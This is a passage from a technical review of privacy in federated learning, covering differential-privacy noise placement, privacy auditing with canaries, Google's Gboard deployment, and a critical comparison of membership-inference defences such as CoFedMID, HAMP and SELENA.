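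Client-level protection suits phones better than hospitals. For ten equally large hospitals, it would have to hide a tenth of all the patients. The noise in the average of $m$ clients' updates has a standard deviation of $\sigma C / m$ per weight. At the same $\sigma$ and $C$, the noise is 650 times smaller for 6,500 phones than for ten hospitals. Recent Gboard training used 6,500 phones per round. Better algorithms can reduce the loss of accuracy from privacy only up to a limit. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) proves a minimum error for any private federated method in the class it studies. In this bound, privacy reduces how much each client's data can contribute.

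Record-level protection is more practical for hospitals, but it is weaker for a patient with several records. For a patient with ten scans, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ per scan can weaken to $\varepsilon = 10$ for all ten together. A hospital can avoid this by clipping each patient's combined contribution instead of each scan's.

### Who adds the noise

With central noise, clients send updates without noise and a trusted server adds noise to the sum. With local noise, each client adds its own before sending its update, so it doesn't have to trust the server. This results in more noise in total. If 100 clients each add enough to protect themselves, the sum has ten times as much noise as a trusted server would have added.

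Clients can avoid the extra noise by using secure aggregation. Each of the 100 clients then adds only a tenth of the noise it would need alone, and the sum contains as much noise as a trusted server would add.

| Noise | What it protects | Attacks it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server adds it to the sum | Usually a client | Outsiders and fellow clients who see the global models | Any attack by the server on clean updates |
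| Each client adds it to its records' gradients | A record | The server's attacks on single records, including FedMIA, ProjRes and planted neurons; later attacks on the global model | Traits that a client's records share |
| Each client adds it to its whole update | A client | The same attacks, and inferring a client's traits | Little, if $\varepsilon$ is small, but the model may be useless |
| Clients share it under secure aggregation | A record or a client | Attacks on the sum and on the global model | Colluding clients can leave out their share of the noise |

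How much each row limits attacks depends on its $\varepsilon$. The planted neuron of Nguyen and colleagues was still at least 77% accurate against one kind of local noise at $\varepsilon = 5$ or more. This is consistent with the limit, since $\varepsilon = 5$ permits 99% accuracy.

Shared noise also helps against the sabotaged models in Pasquini and colleagues' attack. The other clients' gradients are zero, but those clients still add their noise, so the server does not get a noise-free copy of the target's update.

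### The NIST red-team exercise

In the 2025 NIST contest on soybean genetics, teams attacked federated models at different levels of $\varepsilon$. De Carvalho Bertoli, whose attack had the highest overall score for membership inference, analysed the results. Four clients trained models to predict seed coat colour from 125,767 gene variants. These models can easily memorise their data because they have far more features than training records.

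The attacker acted as a malicious server that could query each client's model and colluded with one client. For each of 73 records, it had to identify which client, if any, had trained on it. De Carvalho Bertoli trained seven attack classifiers on the models' predictions. A final classifier, trained on the colluding client's records, combined the seven classifiers' scores with the loss.

The clients used no noise, record-level noise with $\varepsilon = 200$, or record-level noise with $\varepsilon = 10$. Both noise settings used $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The rows on members found come from a separate test on one client's model, with 13 members and 103 non-members. The last row comes from a simulation of federated training.

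| | No noise | $\varepsilon = 200$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy on 73 records | 53.42% | 38.36% | 24.66% |
| 95% confidence interval | 42–64% | 28–50% | 16–36% |
| Members found at an FPR of at most 1% | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Members found by a simplified LiRA | 12 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Accuracy of the simulated model | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

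Random guessing would be right about 26% of the time, so the 38.36% is well above chance, although it would be below the 50% expected from guessing in an ordinary membership test. The 24.66% is close to chance.

At $\varepsilon = 200$, the attack got 28 of the 73 records right (38%), down from 53% on the unprotected models. Random guessing would get about 19 right, and would reach 28 only 1–2% of the time. De Carvalho Bertoli concludes that even $\varepsilon = 200$ is an effective defence, partly because the attack's lead over the runner-up was no longer statistically significant, but the relevant comparison is with guessing. The noise may not explain the whole drop, because the unprotected models also used a different optimiser and a different kind of normalisation layer.

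The rates in the next two rows are imprecise because they are based on only 13 members, and an attack that finds none of them could still have an underlying TPR of up to 25%. LiRA's performance collapsed at $\varepsilon = 200$, but the combined attack still found four members on the same model, so a defence needs testing against several attacks.

At $\varepsilon = 10$ and an FPR of 1%, the formal guarantee allows a TPR of over 99.9%, so it does not explain why the attacks failed. Even if the noise worked like a single Gaussian release with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the limit on TPR would be 37%. The failure is an experimental result about these attacks on these models, and a better attack might succeed.

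### What the noise costs

In the soybean simulation, clients trained for 50 rounds with 1, 5 or 20 local passes over the data per round. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the model's accuracy ranged from 16% to 47%, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four colours. If the models in the exercise had learned as little, the attacks may have failed because those models held little information about their training data. The simulation also divided the data evenly, so the loss of accuracy could be greater when clients have different kinds of data.

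With many more clients, the loss is smaller but still noticeable. Andrew and colleagues trained a next-word prediction model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with 341,000 clients that each took part in one round. The privacy guarantee covered whole clients.

| $\varepsilon$ | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|
| No noise | 25.3% |
| 194 | 24.0% |
| 94 | 23.1% |
| 40 | 21.5% |
| 29 | 20.6% |

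At $\varepsilon = 29$, the model made almost a fifth fewer correct predictions than without noise, yet the guarantee rules out hardly any attacks. However, the formal limit may greatly overstate the actual risk, and auditors try to measure by how much.

### From an attack to a lower bound

If a training procedure satisfies the definition, no attack can exceed the limit. An auditor can therefore turn the limit round and calculate the smallest $\varepsilon$ that is compatible with an attack's success:

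$$\varepsilon \geq \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}, \qquad \varepsilon \geq \ln\frac{1 - \text{FPR} - \delta}{1 - \text{TPR}}$$

The auditor uses the larger of the two values. Because the rates are estimates, *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) replaces them with their least favourable confidence limits.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary, an artificial record that is easy to detect, and 1,000 without it. The attack detects the canary in 200 of the first group and wrongly reports it in 5 of the second. The measured rates are 20% and 0.5%, which give $\ln 40$, or about 3.7. At 95% confidence, the TPR is at least 17.6% and the FPR at most 1.16%, so

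$$\varepsilon \geq \ln\frac{0.176}{0.0116} \approx 2.7$$

The result refutes a developer's claim of $\varepsilon = 2$ at that confidence level. It is compatible with a claim of $\varepsilon = 8$ but doesn't confirm it.

The number of trials also limits how high the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ can go. Even if the attack made no mistakes in all 2,000 trials, the bound would be only about 5.6, so this test could never show that a claim of $\varepsilon = 8$ is false.

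*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) points out that audits are useful because both the mathematical proofs and the software can contain errors. For example, DP-FedLoRA, by Xu and colleagues, appears to add too little noise for its stated guarantee. Each client clips its matrices to length $C$, and the noise formula assumes that changing a record can move a matrix by at most $C$. But two matrices of length $C$ can point in opposite directions, so the distance between them can be $2C$, and the guarantee would then need twice as much noise.

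### Canaries in federated training

Training thousands of federated models is rarely possible, so auditors need methods that use a single training run. In CANIFE, the auditor plays a client whose only record is a canary. To design the canary $z$, the auditor simulates other clients with public data, computes their updates $u_i$, and minimises

$$\sum_i \big(u_i \cdot \nabla \ell(z)\big)^2 + \max\big(C - \lVert \nabla \ell(z) \rVert,\, 0\big)^2$$

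The first term makes the canary's gradient perpendicular to the other clients' updates. The second makes it long enough to reach the clipping limit. The auditor then takes the dot product of the noisy sum of updates and the canary's update. Ideally, the result follows a Gaussian centered at 0 if the canary is absent and at $C^2$ if it is present, so the auditor only has to distinguish between the two.

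Maddock and colleagues paused training at intervals and ran 100 trial rounds without changing the model, half of them with the canary. For models of text and celebrity photographs, the measured $\varepsilon$ per round was 4 to 5 times smaller than the theoretical one. Combined over all of training, the measured $\varepsilon$ was about 6 for a photograph model with a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 50. With 100 trials, the measured $\varepsilon$ for a round can't exceed 3.89, and the calculation used a $\delta$ of 0.01, much larger than usual. Designing a canary took at most ten minutes on a laptop, but real clients would have to spend time on rounds that don't improve the model.

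Andrew and colleagues avoid both the design step and the extra rounds by adding canary clients. Each canary has its own random vector, scaled to the clipping limit, and sends it every time it takes part. In a model with millions of weights, random vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to every real update. After training, the auditor measures the cosine between each canary's vector and the final model.

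For a canary left out of training, the cosine follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. The auditor fits another Gaussian to the cosines of the canaries used in training and calculates $\varepsilon$ from the two Gaussians. If the attacker sees every round, the auditor instead takes each canary's highest cosine with any round's update, and compares the values for canaries used in training with those for canaries left out.

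In the Stack Overflow test, 1,000 canaries joined the 341,000 real clients and reduced the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

| Formal $\varepsilon$ | Estimate if the attacker sees every round | Estimate if the attacker sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

The final model revealed far less than the full series of updates, so a hospital that worries only about people who query the finished model might accept less noise than one that distrusts its partners. But each Stack Overflow client took part only once, and the estimates rose sharply when canaries took part up to eight times. This table therefore understates the exposure of a hospital that joins every round.

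These numbers are estimates, not lower bounds. The estimate in the second row, 382, exceeds the formal limit of 300. A valid lower bound could exceed that limit only by rare chance or if the guarantee were wrong. The corresponding 95% lower bound is 6.24, the highest value that 1,000 canaries can give. Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimate does not bound the worst-case leakage.

### Auditing in one run

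Steinke and colleagues developed a one-run audit that gives a valid lower bound, in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023):

1. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The auditor trains one model on the real data and the included canaries.
3. The auditor scores every canary with a membership attack, guesses "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
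4. The auditor counts the correct guesses and calculates which values of $\varepsilon$ could explain them.

If $\delta$ is 0, each guess is right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$, even if the attacker knows how the other coins fell. Suppose 95 of 100 guesses are right. At 95% confidence, the success probability is at least 89.8%, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(0.898/0.102)$, or about 2.2. Skipping uncertain canaries raises the share of correct guesses, but making too few guesses widens the confidence interval.

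The method tends to give bounds well below the true $\varepsilon$, and much recent work tries to close the gap. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) use each canary's full score instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess. They fit one Gaussian to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded canaries. On centrally trained CIFAR-10 models with a formal $\varepsilon$ of 8, their lower bound was about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for Steinke and colleagues' method and 4.7 for a later refinement.

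Their auditor has access to the noisy gradient at every step, and the bound is valid only if the scores follow the Gaussian model, so part of the gain comes from stronger assumptions. Canary design also matters because canaries in the same run can interfere with each other. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) tries to create canaries that are easy to detect but don't interfere with each other.

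For language models, Mitchell and colleagues use the pretrained model to generate canaries, setting it to produce unusual but mostly grammatical text. They tested these canaries by fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 with LoRA on the energy company Enron's emails. The attack compares how likely a canary is under the fine-tuned model and under the original. It was stronger with these canaries than with earlier designs, and generating them requires knowing only the general format of the private data. The method would suit federated learning in which the server is not allowed to see the clients' texts, although the tests were not federated.

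### What an audit cannot show

An audit can prove that a guarantee is false by finding a high enough lower bound. A low bound doesn't prove that the model is private, because the attack may be weak, the canaries may be hard to memorise, or there may be too few of them. Mitchell and colleagues found that the most easily memorised canaries were more unusual when the LoRA matrices had a higher rank, so a canary design that works well for one model may miss leakage in another.

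An audit's result also applies only to the attacker and the kind of protection it tests. Canary clients test client-level protection, so an auditor checking the protection of a single patient's record needs canary records.

The term "empirical epsilon" can refer to different quantities. It is a lower bound in Steinke and colleagues' work and an estimate in Andrew and colleagues'. One method in *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing toolkit, reports the highest upper confidence limit over all the thresholds it tries. This is a cautious measure of an attack's success, but it can't prove a violation, because sampling error alone could push it above the claimed $\varepsilon$.

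### Differential privacy on Google's keyboard

Google has written publicly about its private federated training since at least 2022, when it published *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022). The post *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) introduced the version in which each client adds part of the noise. Google's Gboard keyboard now uses central noise, which approved programs add inside protected server hardware.

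Daly and colleagues measure the privacy guarantee with zCDP, a form of differential privacy that suits Gaussian noise and whose parameter $\rho$ adds up across releases. The new English model has a $\rho$ of 0.215 for each device, compared with 0.641 for the previous one. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the standard conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. Because the noise is Gaussian, the limits on attacks are tighter than those calculated from $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone. At an FPR of 0.1%, an attacker who sees the released models can correctly identify at most about 0.75% of participating devices under the new guarantee and about 2.5% under the old one.

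In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model did as well as the old one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

Much of the improvement comes from better scheduling. The old system had to use whichever phones were charging and on Wi-Fi, so by round 5,000 one device could take part up to 8 times, as few as 561 rounds apart. The new system collects all the data first and spreads it evenly, so no device takes part more than 3 times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. At $\rho = 0.232$, this reduces the necessary noise multiplier from 9.54 to 5.16.

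Hospitals could adopt a similar schedule, but they can't match the scale. The new English model used data from 11.8 million devices, with 6,500 contributions per round. It is also small by current standards, since the largest model trained on the new system has about 10 million weights.

Outsiders can check the guarantee by reading the program, which Google publishes in a log before phones upload data for it. The published example includes a maximum for $\rho$. This checks the code without running an attack, and it still relies on the protected hardware. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect signals in Google's platform that an insider could use to get around the guarantee.

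The guarantee also covers only one training run. If the same phone's data were used to train three models, each with a $\rho$ of 0.215, the total $\rho$ would be 0.645, about the same as for the previous English model alone.

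## Defences without a formal guarantee

Differential privacy limits every attack, but a small $\varepsilon$ often makes the model much less accurate. Heuristic defences try to preserve accuracy by removing only the signals that known attacks use. No proof limits what a new attack could achieve against them, so the evidence for each one comes from tests.

### What each kind of defence leaves behind

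Bai and colleagues point out that defences for centrally trained models are mainly designed to make the model's outputs look the same for members and non-members. A federation also has to protect the updates and every earlier version of the model.

With sparsification, a client sends only the larger entries of its gradient and sets the rest to zero. The remaining entries can still point to an unusual record, because such records often have large gradients. A client can also add noise to every entry without clipping. This does not limit a record's contribution, so a record with a very large gradient may still stand out.

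Regularisation discourages the model from fitting single records closely. Mixup, for example, trains on blends, such as 70% of one image and 30% of another, with labels mixed in the same proportions. Each blend's gradient still depends on the original images, so attacks that compare gradients can still work. Early stopping ends training before the model memorises much, but it treats all records alike. It also does not protect against attacks such as ProjRes, which can use a gradient from the first pass over the data.

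RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling too far. When a batch's average loss drops below a threshold, the client takes a step that raises it. With a threshold of 0.6, a typical member's loss may end up close to a typical non-member's. But a model that never trained on a particular mislabelled image might have a loss of 5 on it, so if that image is a member and its loss is held at 0.6, it remains easy to recognise.

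HAMP trains on softened labels, which assign some probability to wrong classes, and rewards the model for spreading probability across classes. When someone queries the finished model, HAMP also replaces the probabilities with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. Aerni and colleagues got around this by ignoring the probabilities and recording only which of 18 shifted or flipped copies of each image the model classified correctly. On mislabelled images, this attack found over ten percentage points more of the members than LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a federation, the server and clients have the weights and can compute the original probabilities, so only HAMP's training method can protect against them.

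Distillation trains a second model, the student, on the predictions of teacher models. In SELENA, 25 teachers train on overlapping parts of the data, and the student learns each record's label only from teachers that never saw that record. These predictions provably leak nothing about a record if the attacker queries only that record. However, the student also learns from similar records. If Anna's record contains a wrong diagnosis and Beth's record is almost identical, teachers that trained on Anna's record may give Beth the same wrong diagnosis and pass it on to the student. In tests, LiRA found 13.8% of mislabelled members at an FPR of 0.1%, but 52.7% when each mislabelled image had a duplicate that was also in the training data half the time.

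### CoFedMID: defending as a coalition

*United We Defend* (January 2026) introduces CoFedMID, a three-part defence for clients that trust each other, such as hospitals under one administration. A randomly chosen client coordinates the group without seeing the others' data or models.

First, each client trains only on certain classes in each round, and the classes rotate. On CIFAR-100, the number per client falls from 50 to 20 over the course of training. The coordinator tries to cover all classes with little overlap. If $d$ clients each receive $m$ of $N$ classes, at least one pair must share

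$$\left\lceil \frac{m(dm-N)}{N(d-1)} \right\rceil$$

classes. For five clients with 50 of 100 classes each, this is 19. Two clients can divide the classes without overlap at first, but by the end they cover only 40 of the 100, so the model depends on the other clients for the rest.

Second, from round 10, each client reuses some of the records it left out. It sorts its records by loss into ten groups and chooses one with a bandit algorithm, which favours groups whose reuse has improved the model but still tries others. To limit memorisation of these records, the client softens their labels. If the model gives the true class a probability of 70%, the soft label keeps that 70% and divides the other 30% evenly among the remaining classes.

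Third, the clients add noise that cancels when the server averages their models. The coordinator draws a random number $\delta'_k$ for each client and adjusts it using the clients' weights in the average, $w_k$:

$$\delta_k = \delta'_k - \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j^2}\sum_j w_j\,\delta'_j$$

Suppose Hospital A has 3,000 records and Hospital B has 1,000, so their weights are 3 and 1. The draws are 0.2 and −0.1. Their weighted sum is $3 \times 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.5$, and the squared weights add up to 10. The noise is therefore

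$$\delta_A = 0.2 - \tfrac{3}{10} \times 0.5 = 0.05, \qquad \delta_B = -0.1 - \tfrac{1}{10} \times 0.5 = -0.15$$

If one of the model's weights is 0.40 at A and 0.80 at B, the hospitals send 0.45 and 0.65. The weighted average is 0.50 with or without the noise.

This noise only blurs an update, unlike the masks in secure aggregation, and it affects only the last layers. If A and B are partners, A can also work out B's noise from its own. As described, each client adds a single number to all the affected weights, about two million in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. If so, a server could probably estimate that number from the average change in those weights and subtract it.

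### Results against seven attacks

Zhu and colleagues reported that FedMIA withstood six defences, so a new defence needs to be tested against attacks that follow training over many rounds. *United We Defend* tested seven such attacks on a ResNet18 that ten clients trained on evenly divided CIFAR-100 data. The table shows results when two of the clients use a defence. Its fourth and fifth columns give the best result among the seven attacks.

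| Defence | FedMIA-II: AUC | SeqMIA: AUC | Highest AUC | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Change in model accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 12.4% | – |
| Sparsification | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 20.1% | −1 |
| Noise without clipping | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 14.7% | +1 |
| DP-SGD | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 15.6% | −1 |
| Mixup | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 16.7% | −1 |
| RelaxLoss | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 14.5% | −1 |
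| HAMP, training method only | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 21.1% | −3 |
| CoFedMID | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 3.1% | −1 |

CoFedMID is the only defence in the table that lowers the highest true-positive rate (TPR). With HAMP, FedMIA-II's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62, but its TPR rose from 12.4% to 21.1%. Some of the other increases are small compared with the variation between runs. Several of the paper's averages over the seven attacks don't match the individual results. For example, the paper gives HAMP's average AUC as 0.55, but its seven results average 0.60.

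The Mixup result is hard to interpret. Under the stated setting, the blending proportion comes from a Beta distribution with a parameter of 0.01, which almost always gives a value very near 0 or 1. In more than 95% of blends, the fainter image would make up less than 1% of the result, so training should be nearly the same as without Mixup. Yet accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when all ten clients used Mixup, so the stated setting may not be the one used.

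Results with all ten clients defending show even more clearly why a single attack is not enough:

| Defence | FedMIA-II: AUC | FedMIA-II: TPR at 0.1% FPR | SeqMIA: AUC | SeqMIA: TPR at 0.1% FPR | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 0.53 | 1.4% | 0.98 | 46.8% | −16 |
| Mixup | 0.58 | 7.4% | 0.98 | 25.5% | −21 |
| HAMP, training method only | 0.64 | 3.4% | 0.99 | 59.7% | −14 |
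| CoFedMID | 0.54 | 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.6% | −4 |

DP-SGD protects slightly better than CoFedMID against FedMIA-II, as measured by AUC, but a server can choose to use SeqMIA instead, which separates members from non-members almost perfectly under DP-SGD. Averaging AUC across attacks would hide this weakness. If a tester added five attacks that did no better than guessing, DP-SGD's average AUC would be only 0.57, although the server could still achieve 0.98 with SeqMIA. SeqMIA was even more successful against the first three defences than against no defence, possibly because it learns from labelled examples and can pick up whatever new pattern a defence creates.

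When the clients' data were very uneven (Dirichlet parameter 0.5) and two clients used CoFedMID, FedMIA-II found 0.2% of members, down from 76%. The much simpler loss-series attack still found 11.6%.

Most of CoFedMID's protection comes from its first part, class rotation. With five clients defending, class rotation alone lowered SeqMIA's AUC from 0.89 to 0.59 and reduced accuracy by four points. Reusing records recovered two of those points but raised the AUC to 0.64, and adding noise lowered it back to 0.59. Without the softened labels, SeqMIA's AUC was 0.80.

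### When only some clients defend themselves

A defence can make its users stand out, as in the earlier example of two defended hospitals among ten. An attacker can use the contrast between the high loss on the defended hospitals' patient records and the low loss on the other hospitals' records.

CoFedMID itself seems to have this problem on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data. FedMIA-II had an AUC of 0.57 without a defence and 0.38 with CoFedMID. An AUC of 0.38 means that non-members usually score higher than members, so an attacker who reverses the ranking gets 0.62, which is better than against no defence. Any AUC below 0.5 needs this check before it is taken as evidence of protection. The 0.57 and 0.38 come without a measure of variation, and a separate test without a defence also gave 0.62, so it is uncertain whether CoFedMID increased the leak.

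If all clients use the same defence, this contrast disappears, but the loss of accuracy grows. With CoFedMID, the loss rose from one percentage point with two defenders to four points with ten. Clients that don't defend themselves lose accuracy too, because everyone receives the same global model. SeqMIA's results against the other three defences show that protection isn't guaranteed even when every client uses the defence.

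### An attack designed for CoFedMID

*United We Defend* also tests an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker knows which clients belong to the coalition and averages their models, which cancels the noise. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack on the average. The table gives the results for FedMIA-II on CIFAR-100.

| Clients defending | Ordinary attack: AUC | Ordinary attack: TPR at 0.1% FPR | Adaptive attack: AUC | Adaptive attack: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
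|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 12.4% | 0.68 | 1.5% |
| Two | 0.57 | 3.1% | 0.56 | 5.5% |
| Five | 0.51 | 0.5% | 0.55 | 5.4% |

The paper concludes that CoFedMID is robust because it protects about as well against the adaptive version of FedMIA-II as against the ordinary one. The AUCs support this, but with five defenders the adaptive attack's TPR was 5.5%, about eleven times the ordinary attack's. It was also higher than the adaptive attack's TPR when clients used no defence. CoFedMID still helped, because 5.5% is less than half the ordinary attack's TPR without a defence.

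An attacker could also exploit the class rotation by using only the rounds that include the target's class. The attacker can probably tell from a client's update which classes it used in a round, because training on a few classes makes the model predict them more often. Suppose Anna's record gets a FedMIA score of 0.97 in rounds that use her diagnosis and 0.50 in the others. If half the rounds use it, her average score is about 0.74 across all rounds but 0.97 across the rounds the attacker keeps. Other patients with the same diagnosis would also score higher in those rounds, so measuring the attacker's gain would require a test.

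### How weak tests flatter a defence

The same problems affect defences for centrally trained models. Aerni and colleagues examined five such defences and found three weaknesses in their earlier evaluations. Those evaluations averaged attack success over all records, which hides the most vulnerable ones. They used attacks that were old or ignored how the defence worked, and they compared the defence with differentially private models that were far less accurate. None of the five evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the defended models reached 88% to 93%.

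Aerni and colleagues repeated the tests with stronger attacks and 500 canaries. The best canaries were mislabelled images for most defences, duplicated images with wrong labels for SELENA, and images from another collection for self-supervised learning, which learns most of its features without labels. They also tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, for example by averaging each image's gradient over several distorted copies. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

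| Defence | Model accuracy | LiRA on ordinary records | Adapted attack on canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Distillation on synthetic images | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
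| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Distillation on synthetic images appears to be one of the best defences for ordinary records but one of the worst for canaries. Its student model is never trained on real images, yet the attack still identifies 72% of the mislabelled members. For this defence and RelaxLoss, both columns use LiRA, so the increase in attack success comes from the choice of records. For HAMP and self-supervised learning, the two columns also use different attacks.

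In tests by Aerni and colleagues, DP-SGD at 88% accuracy leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the heuristic defences. Its formal guarantee was almost meaningless, with an $\varepsilon$ above 3,000 at medium accuracy and above $10^8$ at high accuracy, so DP-SGD was also a heuristic defence in these tests. Clipping probably helps because it limits how far even a very unusual record can move the weights. The protection largely disappeared at about 92% accuracy.

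Apart from a test on self-supervised learning, these results come from one image collection and from attackers who saw only the finished model. In the federated tests above, a similar DP-SGD baseline failed against SeqMIA, which tracks each client's model over many rounds. DP-SGD may therefore not outperform other defences when the attacker is at the server.

### Two federated defences by the same criteria

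CoFedMID meets some of these criteria. Its evaluation includes TPR at a low FPR, an adaptive attack and a DP-SGD baseline based on the one by Aerni and colleagues. With two defenders, CoFedMID and DP-SGD each lose about one point of accuracy, so the comparison is fair, and CoFedMID leaks less. With ten defenders, DP-SGD leaks more and loses more accuracy than CoFedMID, though the evaluation covers only three noise levels.

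The evaluation has no canaries. It gives separate results for each class and client on CIFAR-10, where SeqMIA's TPR never exceeds 1.27%, but these are still averages over many records. This gap matters because the second part of CoFedMID tends to reuse high-loss records, which according to the paper are often outliers and more vulnerable to attack. Softened labels may not protect these records enough, and mislabelled canaries would test this directly.

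*FinP* (2025) proposes a defence meant to reduce differences in privacy risk between clients. In its membership test, the server adds a dummy client to learn how updates relate to known training records, then trains a classifier on gradient cosines in every round. The defence lowered the attack's accuracy by an average of 5.15%. Accuracy is an average-case metric, so it doesn't show how many members the attacker can identify with few false positives. Retraining in each round lets the classifier partly adjust to the defence, but an attack designed for FinP could do better.

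On handwritten characters, the strongest version of the FinP defence lowered the source inference attack's average accuracy from 39.3% to 30.7% and its accuracy on the most exposed client from 49.7% to 39.1%. The model's own accuracy fell from 65.0% to 60.1%. Differences in risk between clients grew relative to the average, with the coefficient of variation rising from 0.305 to 0.408.

The evidence for FISGuard, Jiang and Shen's defence for language models, has a similar gap because they tested it only against the attack it was designed to stop.

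### Making a comparison fair

A defence can nearly always reduce leakage by making the model less accurate, so defences should be compared at similar model accuracy. Aerni and colleagues did this by tuning each defence for the most privacy at an accuracy of at least 88%. Results from separate papers rarely allow such a comparison. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) lists model accuracy under various defences, with and without an attack. A hospital can use such a list to find defences to consider, but not to rank defences that were tested on different models and data.

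Testers should run the same set of attacks against each defence, retraining or redesigning them for that defence, and judge it by the strongest result. Taking the highest of several noisy results slightly overstates leakage. Testers can avoid this by choosing the strongest attack in one set of training runs and measuring its success in another.

Testing 500 canaries with LiRA, as Aerni and colleagues did, would require 64 complete federated training runs. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) propose an alternative to shadow models that takes less computation. They compare the model's confidence in a candidate image with its confidence in similar images that it wasn't trained on. The attack is stronger when the confidence in the similar images comes from an early version of the model, which has memorised less. An outsider would rarely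 have an early version, but a federated server has one from every round. The method has been tested only on centrally trained models, and the published results for computer-generated lookalikes use the best of 36 settings, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

A defence also has to suit the access an attacker would have in the intended use. HAMP's random probabilities can help a hospital that lets outsiders query its model, but not one worried about attacks by the server. CoFedMID's noise addresses attacks on individual updates and cancels when the updates are summed. The noise adds no protection if the federation already uses secure aggregation, because the server then sees only the sum.

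Finally, the defences should have similar budgets for computation and communication. CoFedMID increased local training time by about half on CIFAR-100 and by 3% on Tiny ImageNet, and added only about 20 kilobytes of communication over the whole training run. SELENA has to train 25 teachers before the student. A hospital that can run this much training could use the time to tune DP-SGD instead, so the DP-SGD baseline should get the same budget.
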